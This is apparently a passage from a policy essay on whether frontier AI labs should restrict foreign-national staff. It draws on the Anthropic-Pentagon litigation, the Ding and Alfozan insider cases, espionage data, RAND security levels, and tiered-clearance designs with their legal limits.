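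Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then told the court in a declaration that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including many from China, and that this added to the risk because they might comply with China's National Intelligence Law. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, replied in his own declaration that Anthropic staff had gone through security clearance vetting. As far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company where cleared staff had built the models meant for classified networks.

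Ramasamy's answer covers the cleared staff but not their uncleared colleagues, who also work on the company's models. Michael's argument is incomplete too, because a month earlier the Pentagon had agreed to put OpenAI's models on its classified networks, and OpenAI also employs many foreign researchers. If employing foreign staff were enough to make a supplier unsafe, the Pentagon would have had few frontier labs to buy from.

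Anthropic got different results in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March, calling it "arbitrary and capricious" in her order, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. She ruled for the company again in August. She found that the government could not impose sweeping penalties based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of the administration's views, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

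On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) traces the Pentagon's decision to Anthropic's refusal to relax the limits in its contract. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue was trust, and Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). Since the dispute was about contract terms, the Pentagon's win is weak evidence that foreign employees make a lab unsafe.

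### Linwei Ding and Google's computer designs

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own Chinese company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

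The 2024 indictment describes simple methods. Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office so that Ding would appear to be at work while he was in China. Google did not question him until December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a Shanghai talent program, in which he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts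 but let the theft counts stand. The judge found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding hoped "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, Zhisuan, and on a Beijing investment firm and three related entities. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds (China Money Network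 (2026), *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

Ding's case doesn't fit the argument from the National Intelligence Law well, because the trial produced no evidence that a Chinese official had asked him for anything, and he apparently wanted to get rich. But a rule against foreign nationals would have stopped him whatever his motive, and his stolen files would have been useful to the Chinese state if his business had succeeded. Closer monitoring of uploads might also have stopped him, and would work equally well on an American who wanted to take the files to a US startup.

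### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the conference room

Alfozan's case is at a much earlier stage, and he denies the charge. He had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Around September 30, 2026, staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier.

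The complaint, as summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), relies on several kinds of evidence:

- Cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it or attend meetings there.
- He had searched an internal tool for executives' locations and meeting-room calendars.
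- A chatbot account in his wife's name, which shared identifiers with his own, had received questions about building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card.
- On October 5 he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. OpenAI had already removed the device.
- The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended and found a similar recorder next to his wallet and ID.

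The FBI arrested the OpenAI engineer on October 9, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia with his wife and baby son on one-way tickets. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI project, and that he replied that he meant to stay at OpenAI until his shares vested. They also say that a Saudi military official bought the tickets the engineer's wife and son later used to leave the country. His lawyers answered that the official was the wife's brother-in-law and used no military money, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*.

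The Saudi former OpenAI engineer faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty on November 6. Judge Alex Tse first kept him in jail as a flight risk, troubled by a Saudi consulate's offer to pay bail of any size, but released him on November 24 on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

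The defense told Tse that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume their investigation was over (Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026)). The FBI was still considering economic espionage and trade secret charges in late October.

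Alfozan is a permanent resident, so a clearance requirement would have excluded him but ordinary export controls would not have. A ban on Chinese citizens would not have excluded him either. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's limits on who could attend executive meetings had already forced him to take a risk that got him caught within days.

Neither man was an American citizen, but two cases can't show that foreign staff are more dangerous than their American colleagues. If about 44% of technical staff at frontier labs are noncitizens, as estimated earlier, two employees picked at random would both be noncitizens about 19% of the time (0.44 × 0.44).

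### Spies who were American citizens

Researchers have much more data on spies in government. Katherine Herbig, working for the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related crimes between 1947 and 2015. Naturalized citizens made up roughly one-fifth of the offenders before 1990 and roughly a third from 1990 on.

Most of the spies were born American, including Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who sold secrets to Moscow and did enormous damage. But a third were naturalized citizens, who made up only about 6% of the US population in 2015. The right comparison is with their share of people who had access to secrets, which the government doesn't publish. That share might be higher than 6%, since intelligence agencies need people who grew up speaking foreign languages.

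The data are also of limited use for judging a citizenship rule, because they cover Americans. Green card and visa holders rarely had access to classified information, so few of them could have stolen it. The data do show that spying by Americans is a serious problem, which the rule would not solve. Even at Los Alamos during World War II, three of the four known spies were American by birth.

In a more recent case from the defense industry, Chenguang Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area. He took technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. As a US citizen, he would have passed a citizenship check.

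### Thefts that needed no insider

Some attackers don't need anyone inside the lab. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach in April but did not inform the FBI, and the public didn't learn of it until 2024.

Foreign companies can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. They need only accounts with access to the model, which they can open under false names. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the White House has accused China of doing this on an "industrial scale". A lab staffed entirely by Americans would be just as exposed if it sold access to its models.

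These methods can't replace every kind of insider. Distillation doesn't reveal how a lab trained its model, and an intruder who copies a codebase may not understand which parts matter. A researcher can explain both in conversation. Excluding foreign nationals therefore protects training methods, or at least new ones, more than it protects a model's abilities.

### What happened at the national laboratories and NIST

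Senator Cotton and his colleagues wanted the Energy Department to bar Chinese nationals from every national laboratory, including unclassified sites, information and technology. They were worried about the Genesis Mission, the department's AI program. As many as 3,200 Chinese nationals had been approved for access to the laboratories in recent years, not counting Chinese citizens with green cards. The senators thought there might be hundreds or thousands of those.

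The department's March 2026 order bars Chinese citizens only from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, as Congress had required. The other laboratories can still admit Chinese researchers after a review. This policy is more targeted than the one the senators requested, because the most damaging secrets are at the weapons laboratories, while much of the research elsewhere is published in journals.

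Supporters of a wider ban point to China's theft of American warhead secrets, which came to light in the 1990s. The Washington Times, citing the CIA, reported that the stolen secrets covered every deployed US warhead. In a more cautious assessment published in 1999, the intelligence agencies concluded that spying had probably sped up China's weapons program, but that China had also learned from published material, contacts with scientists and its own research.

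The search for the person responsible shows why relying on origin is risky. Investigators concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan. He had been a US citizen since the 1970s, so a ban on Chinese nationals would not have applied to him. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, but never with giving anything to China. He spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in 2000, and the judge apologized to him.

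The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, went further in one respect by restricting foreign researchers even though it does no classified research. In early 2026, before seeing any written rules, its staff learned in meetings that new limits were coming. The agency considered researchers from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria high risk. Patrick Gallagher, a former NIST director, said it was very difficult to see what security benefit the limits could have. They may help protect the confidential company information that NIST handles, but a lab could protect that information without restricting people who work on other projects.

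Neither agency appears to have published how many researchers left because of these limits or how many thefts the limits prevented. The best measure of departures comes from universities. Yu Xie and colleagues tracked scientists of Chinese descent through the addresses on their papers and found that their departures from the United States rose by about 75% after the China Initiative began in 2018. About two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities probably account for part of the increase. Most leading AI researchers have stayed. Only a tenth of the Chinese-trained group in the Carnegie study had moved to Chinese institutions.

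### How many honest people a rule excludes for each spy

The lab in the earlier example had 1,000 technical staff, of whom 435 were noncitizens. Nobody knows how many frontier lab employees are spies, so the rates below are invented. The rate for noncitizens is set at four times the rate for citizens.

| | Noncitizens | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 435 | 565 |
| Assumed rate of spies | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 |
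| Expected number of spies | 0.87 | 0.28 |

If the lab excludes all noncitizens, it loses 499 honest people for every spy it removes, but the chance that it has at least one spy falls from 68% to 25%. If the lab then hires 435 more citizens to replace the people it lost, the chance rises to 39%, because some of the new staff may be spies too. A foreign intelligence service that can no longer place its own nationals might also try harder to recruit Americans, which would raise the chance further.

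Whether the rule is worthwhile depends not only on the ratio of honest people to spies, but also on how much damage a spy would do and how much it costs to exclude noncitizens. Suppose each excluded noncitizen costs the lab $5 million in delayed research. Excluding all 435 would cost about $2.2 billion and remove 0.87 spies on average, so the rule would be worthwhile only if one spy would do more than $2.5 billion of damage.

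A spy who copies designs that will be out of date in two years might do much less damage than that, but the damage might be far greater if the spy copies the weights of a model that can break into military networks. Officials could reasonably accept hundreds of wrongful exclusions to prevent that kind of theft. People who agree on every number in the table can therefore still disagree about the rule if they differ on how much damage a spy would do.

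Exclusion can also do harm that the $5 million figure leaves out, depending on where the excluded people go next. The country loses little if they join another American lab. But if even a few senior researchers join a Chinese lab, they take years of experience with them, and the rule may transfer more knowledge than a spy would have.

A lab can also reduce the damage any one employee could do. Suppose a spy could do $10 billion of damage by copying the weights. Excluding noncitizens would prevent an expected $8.7 billion of damage, well above its cost. If the lab first made the weights so hard to copy that a spy could do only $1 billion of damage, exclusion would prevent an expected $870 million, less than its cost. Making the weights harder to copy would also limit the damage from spies who are American citizens.

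## Designs that admit uncleared and foreign staff to part of the work

If a lab divides its work so that each person can reach only part of it, it can limit the damage a spy could do. The same divisions could let the lab keep most of its noncitizen staff, since only the most sensitive part of the work would need clearances. In the earlier example of a lab with 1,000 technical staff, this could reduce the number of posts that require citizenship from 1,000 to about 140. The design would fail if officials kept adding work to the most sensitive part, or if staff outside it could no longer do useful research.

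### An open ring around a cleared core

In the simplest design, a small cleared group looks after the model weights and the computers, and everyone else works outside that group. Sella Nevo, whose RAND study defined five security levels for AI models, told AI Frontiers that most lab work would not require direct read access to the weights, even at the highest level, Security Level 5 (SL5).

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the government own a highly secure AI data center and run it with private partners, much as it runs the national laboratories. Only vetted people needed at the site could enter. Interfaces to the weights, including those for a lab's own staff, could limit how much data comes out. If the weights take up two terabytes and the system lets out 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them, even if nobody noticed.

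A noncitizen in the open ring could test new methods on small models, prepare public data and write training code for the core to run. She could also query an unreleased model if officials allowed it. She could not work directly on the weights, which rules out much research on how models work internally.

Methods that work on a small model sometimes fail on a large one, and staff in the ring would depend on the core to tell them, because only the core would see the failure. They would also depend on the core for access to unreleased models. If officials limited that access to cleared staff, people in the ring could fall so far behind that the lab would have little reason to employ them.

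### Compartments by asset

A lab can also divide its secrets by subject. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels for model weights to cover training methods and other know-how. Such knowledge is valuable because better methods have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, but one person can reveal it in a short conversation. Compartments, which Groves used in the Manhattan Project, limit how many methods any one person can reveal.

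| RAND level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main demands on staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Security training; sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Screening of new hires; monitoring for unusual behavior; a secrecy agreement for each compartment |
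| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Approval for foreign travel; reporting of relationships; mandatory vacations; searches on leaving |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Clearances or equivalent vetting; no remote work; possibly living on site |

RAND's first four security levels do not depend on citizenship. At level 5, only people within a single country's clearance system could see the protected methods, and the lab would not routinely share them with foreign staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend a level for any particular lab. A lab could protect its most important methods at level 5 and the others at level 3, where foreign researchers could still work on them.

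The paper illustrates the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the other team's leader gives her a summary. At level 3, the summary passes through a channel that records the transfer. At level 4, two people must also approve it, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and someone delivers it in person on a storage device.

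From level 2 up, Dr. Chen gets her answer without seeing the recipe, and a foreign colleague could get the same answer at any level where the lab allowed the transfer. But she has to know what to ask, because if the recipe fails on an unusual kind of data she has never thought about, a summary that answers her question may not mention it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that confining each person to one top compartment would be particularly hard in AI, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

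### Technology control plans

Companies that handle export-controlled technology already employ foreign staff under technology control plans, which are written rules on who may access which technology and under what safeguards. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

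Just Security argues that frontier labs should adapt these plans, with one important change. Other companies record who opened a controlled file, but a lab should record its employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

Vetting would depend on what each job lets a person do. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or run cyber or weapons tests would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move a model's raw weights or switch off its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. A noncitizen could hold almost any of these jobs, including those with custody of the weights, though some would need an export licence and a few weapons tests would probably remain closed to Chinese nationals.

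A technology control plan cannot give anyone access to classified information, so it works only for the part of a lab that officials leave unclassified. Its records are also useful only if someone checks them. If 800 people each send 100 prompts a day to internal models, the lab has 80,000 exchanges a day to check, plus those of its AI agents, so software would have to do most of the checking.

### Screening by contacts instead of nationality

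Just Security models the review of foreign contacts on section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for military technology. The section, published in the eCFR as *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, lets foreign companies that receive unclassified American military technology share it with employees from third countries without asking the US government about each one. An American lab can copy the method but can't use the exemption for its own staff.

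The foreign company can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must have employees sign a nondisclosure agreement and must screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. Such contacts include regularly traveling to one of these countries, having a home or business ties there, being paid from there, and staying in contact with the country's agents or nationals. The company must keep the screening records for five years and show them to American officials on request.

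Under the rule, nationality alone does not bar anyone. But an employee with substantive contacts in the most restricted countries, which include China and Iran, is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. Officials had in mind only relationships that could lead to technology being diverted, but a cautious company lawyer might also count a researcher's weekly calls to her mother in Chengdu. Applied that way, the test would exclude many of the same people as a ban on Chinese nationals, although it would not exclude those whose families had left China.

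The test should work better for other groups. An Iranian-born Canadian who left Iran as a child and has no ties there could pass it easily, while an American with a paid consulting job in Shanghai might not. A citizenship rule would exclude the Canadian and admit the American.

### What the SL5 draft asks of staff

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, wants American labs to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, contains the group's first draft rules. The rules are meant to protect against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, years to prepare and as much as $1 billion.

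The draft divides a lab's jobs into five sensitivity levels by how much access each job gives to protected models and critical systems. Everyone fills out a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The lab checks the answers against sources that a private company may lawfully use. From the third level up, staff report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs. At the fourth level, the lab also interviews the employee and references, and staff give notice of travel. The fifth level is for people with custody of the model weights, who also accept restrictions after they leave. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

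Since access determines the level, a noncitizen could in principle reach the top one. The investigation is the weak point, because a private company can't search intelligence files or ask a foreign government about an applicant. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can be good enough. A differently worded version of the rule, in SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, lets labs either use their own sensitivity levels or enter a partnership in which the government investigates and decides. The partnership would give the strongest assurance, but if it led to ordinary clearances, it would also bring back the citizenship requirement for those jobs.

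Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government must treat the labs' security as its own responsibility and not as a private business decision. The government could take on more responsibility without requiring more clearances. Nevo suggested that two federal agencies design a screening process for AI staff that takes hiring speed into account, and such a process could be open to noncitizens.

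One of the draft's building rules could undo much of the benefit of its five levels. The draft places the weights in closed "enclaves" inside a wider research network, where staff and AI systems can experiment more freely. Every terminal on that wider network must be inside a "Red Zone", a room built to much the same standard as rooms for secret intelligence. Only people at the fifth level may be in a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. A third-level researcher would therefore need an escort whenever she used the research network.

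### Allied staff and escorts

Staff from allied countries could work on some classified projects under their own governments' clearances, and recent rules have made this easier for British and Australian staff. Under section 126.18, a British engineer who is also a citizen of, say, Nigeria can receive certain classified military technology without a separate licence. She must work for an approved British or Australian organization and hold a clearance equivalent to Secret or higher.

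Like the other arrangements for allied clearances, this one suits joint projects better than it suits the British staff already at American labs. It could also fail because, once an agency has trained a model on a set of reports, it can't easily share some of them with an ally and withhold others. If even one dataset is closed to foreigners, officials may decide that the whole model is too.

People without clearances can work in closed areas while a cleared escort watches them. This works well for an electrician repairing a cooling pump. It works badly when the escort doesn't understand the job, as Microsoft's "digital escorts" showed.

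In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems, which held sensitive but unclassified data. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they told an American escort with a clearance what to do, and the escort entered the commands. Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that escorts could not really tell whether the work was malicious.

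Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days, and in August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an outside audit. Nobody has shown publicly that any of the engineers did harm. But the arrangement let engineers in China decide what was done on the system while still satisfying a rule about who could access it.

A lab could avoid this mistake by using escorts who could do the work themselves, but engineers who can judge whether a change to the training code is safe are scarce, and escorting takes them away from their own work. Having them give a second approval only for specific actions takes less of their time. According to AI Frontiers, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorized people to approve decisions on sensitive data after Edward Snowden's leaks. A lab could require the same for copying weights or changing a security setting and let ordinary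 work go ahead without a second approval.

### A 1,000-person lab in three tiers

Suppose the example lab combines a cleared core with graduated vetting. As before, it employs 435 noncitizens, and 800 of its staff use the newest model. The numbers of posts are invented, but they are based on the closures that seemed easiest to justify earlier: weapons tests, custody of the raw weights and control of the computers.

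| Tier | Work | Posts | Checks | Citizens only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Public data, small models, general software | 200 | Immigration status and government lists | No |
| Controlled | Research and testing with unreleased models, through an interface that records use | 660 | Questionnaire, review of foreign contacts, repeat screening, export licences where needed | No |
| Core | Weapons tests (30), raw weights (40), computer administration (40), security and classified customers (30) | 140 | Top Secret clearance; two people for critical actions | Yes |

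If noncitizens are spread evenly, they hold about 61 of the 140 core posts and would have to move to another tier. Some citizens would also have to move because they would fail the investigation or refuse its conditions. With the earlier pass rates and willingness to apply, about 35% of this lab's staff could be cleared, so only 49 of the 140 people in core posts could stay. The lab would have to fill the other 91 posts, and could choose from about 304 clearable people elsewhere in the lab.

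A lab that cleared everyone would be in a much worse position.

| | Everyone cleared | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that need a citizen | 1,000 | 140 |
| Current staff who could stay at the lab | About 350 | Potentially all 1,000 |
| Current staff who would have to leave | About 650 | None because of clearances |
| Core posts to fill with other staff | Not applicable | About 91 |

The count assumes that the 304 people have the right skills, which is doubtful for the 40 posts that involve raw weights. In the earlier example of a team that trains the newest model, only an Iranian and a Canadian could fix a failing training run. They could still advise the core if officials left the run's measurements unclassified, but they could not inspect the model itself to find the fault.

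The result depends heavily on the size of the core. If officials also classified the lab's best training methods, and 300 people in the controlled tier used them, the core would need 440 cleared people, but only about 350 of the lab's staff could be cleared. The lab would have to recruit from outside or do less work. On these assumptions, the design stops working when the core exceeds about a third of all posts.

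The SL5 draft's rule on Red Zones could have a larger effect. If all 800 users of the newest model had to work in Red Zones, and the lab used government clearances in place of the draft's fifth level, all 800 posts would have to go to citizens unless the lab provided escorts. Even if each escort could watch three people, the 660 people in the controlled tier would need 220 escorts, more than the number of people in the core. Letting the controlled tier use a recorded interface from ordinary offices would avoid the problem but give up some protection against spies and listening devices.

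### Whether walls slow research or leak

The strongest objection to access tiers is that they could disrupt model research, in which researchers share one codebase, compare results every day and find mistakes by talking to people on other teams. Restrictions between tiers could stop a useful idea from reaching the person who needs it, while a determined spy could still learn a lot from casual conversation.

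Nobody appears to have measured how much compartments slow a frontier lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts who wanted strict measures generally didn't deny the high cost, and those who stressed the cost generally didn't deny the security need. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. Only one participant in the study's workshop was listed as an expert in AI research, while eight worked in security engineering or security leadership, so the participants' views are better evidence about stopping spies than about lost research time.

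A rough calculation suggests that the lab would lose less labor to delays than to requiring clearances for everyone. Suppose each of the 660 people in the controlled tier needs something from the core twice a month, waits three working days each time, and can spend half of the wait on other work. Each loses three of about 21 working days a month, or 14%, which across the tier is equivalent to losing 94 people. If each wait lasted ten days, the loss would be equivalent to 314 people. Requiring clearances for everyone would remove about 650. The calculation leaves out ideas lost because the right two people never talk, which could be the largest loss.

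Leaks are harder to prevent. The experts in the RAND study considered human intelligence the greatest threat, which includes employees who accidentally reveal secrets in casual conversation. AI tools add a newer risk, because a coding assistant that can search the whole codebase may show a programmer in the open tier something from the core. The lab would need to restrict its AI assistants as carefully as its people, perhaps with a separate copy for each tier.

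Existing organizations show that separated teams can do advanced technical work. Lawrence Livermore runs a classified supercomputer, El Capitan, and a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for unclassified science. Staff can solve many software problems on Tuolumne and use the solutions on El Capitan. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies used two teams to copy the function of the IBM PC's basic software. One team studied IBM's code and described what it did in writing, and the other wrote new code from that description without seeing the original. Apple kept much of its hardware and software staff apart while developing the first iPhone.

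The comparison with AI is imperfect. Phoenix had exact requirements for its product, but nobody can fully specify a better training method in advance. It is also easier to separate the work on Livermore's two machines than to separate a model from the research that improves it.

Evidence from the frontier labs is more relevant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company limited how many people knew its most valuable efficiency methods. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that, while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Both companies continued to make rapid progress. But they decided for themselves who had access, and could bring in a foreign expert as soon as a project needed one. A cleared core could not do this, so it would probably lose more from restricting access than these companies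 did.

### Limits in employment and privacy law

A private lab has the most legal freedom to restrict hiring by nationality in its cleared core, the tier where it has the least choice about staff. Federal civil rights law forbids discrimination by national origin but makes an exception for jobs that require a clearance under a law or executive order. Immigration law has a similar exception, and jobs in the cleared core would normally qualify for both.

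The lab would be vetting people for the controlled tier on its own initiative, so refusing to hire permanent residents for that tier would probably break immigration law. Export rules would be a weak justification, because they don't restrict permanent residents. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had used export compliance as a reason to demand extra documents from permanent residents.

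Reviewing contacts is legally safer than asking about citizenship, but it could still lead to discrimination claims. If the review kept nearly all Chinese-born employees out of the controlled tier, they could argue that it discriminated by national origin in practice. The lab would then have to show that its business needed the review. The Trump administration told federal agencies in 2025 to give such claims less priority, but employees can still sue.

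California also limits what a lab may ask or learn. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the state's rules on disclosing outside investigations to employees can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an employee should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep such information and give the lab only a recommendation on access. The employee would then have little chance to correct a mistake unless the government also created a way to appeal.

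Other California laws limit proposals to copy clearance rules. Employers generally can't demand access to an employee's personal social media, except in certain investigations. Most employers can't penalize staff for using marijuana away from work, though jobs that require a federal clearance are exempt. California also doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. A lab could require a former weights custodian to keep its secrets, but it probably could not enforce a restriction under the SL5 draft that kept her from joining a rival.

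Congress could change some of this. Just Security proposes that Congress override California's disclosure rules only for defined sensitive AI jobs. Nevo cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for nuclear plants, which require more intrusive background checks than most employers are allowed to run. A similar law for AI would need to specify precisely which jobs it covers, or a lab could use it to investigate anyone.

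### Signs that a tier system is failing

The clearest warning sign would be growth in the number of cleared posts. If a lab went from 140 cleared posts to 250 in a year without taking on new classified work, officials would probably be restricting jobs to cleared staff because that was easier than separating out the sensitive parts. The lab could guard against this by requiring a written reason for each new cleared post and reopening posts to uncleared staff when they no longer needed a clearance.

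Long waits between tiers would be another sign of trouble. When core staff take two weeks to answer a simple question, people start looking for ways around them. They may keep private copies of code, discuss closed work in personal messages or ask a friend with access to run something for them. A fall in formal requests could therefore mean that people are bypassing the process, if the teams still depend on each other. One way to find such leaks, included in RAND's highest security levels, is to give each group a slightly different version of a document and watch for copies in the wrong place.

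Second approvals can become a formality. If the second person approves every request within a few seconds, the rule adds work but no protection. The lab could test for this by sending harmless requests that a careful reviewer ought to refuse. It should also test whether escorts can explain what the person they are watching has just done.

The lab should also compare outcomes for people from different countries. Suppose the review of foreign contacts rejects 5% of British applicants for the controlled tier and 80% of Chinese applicants, including many whose close relatives live in the United States. The reviewers would then be using nationality as a proxy for foreign contacts. If foreign researchers choose to leave within a year, the lab should ask in exit interviews whether they had enough computing power, good models and interesting problems.
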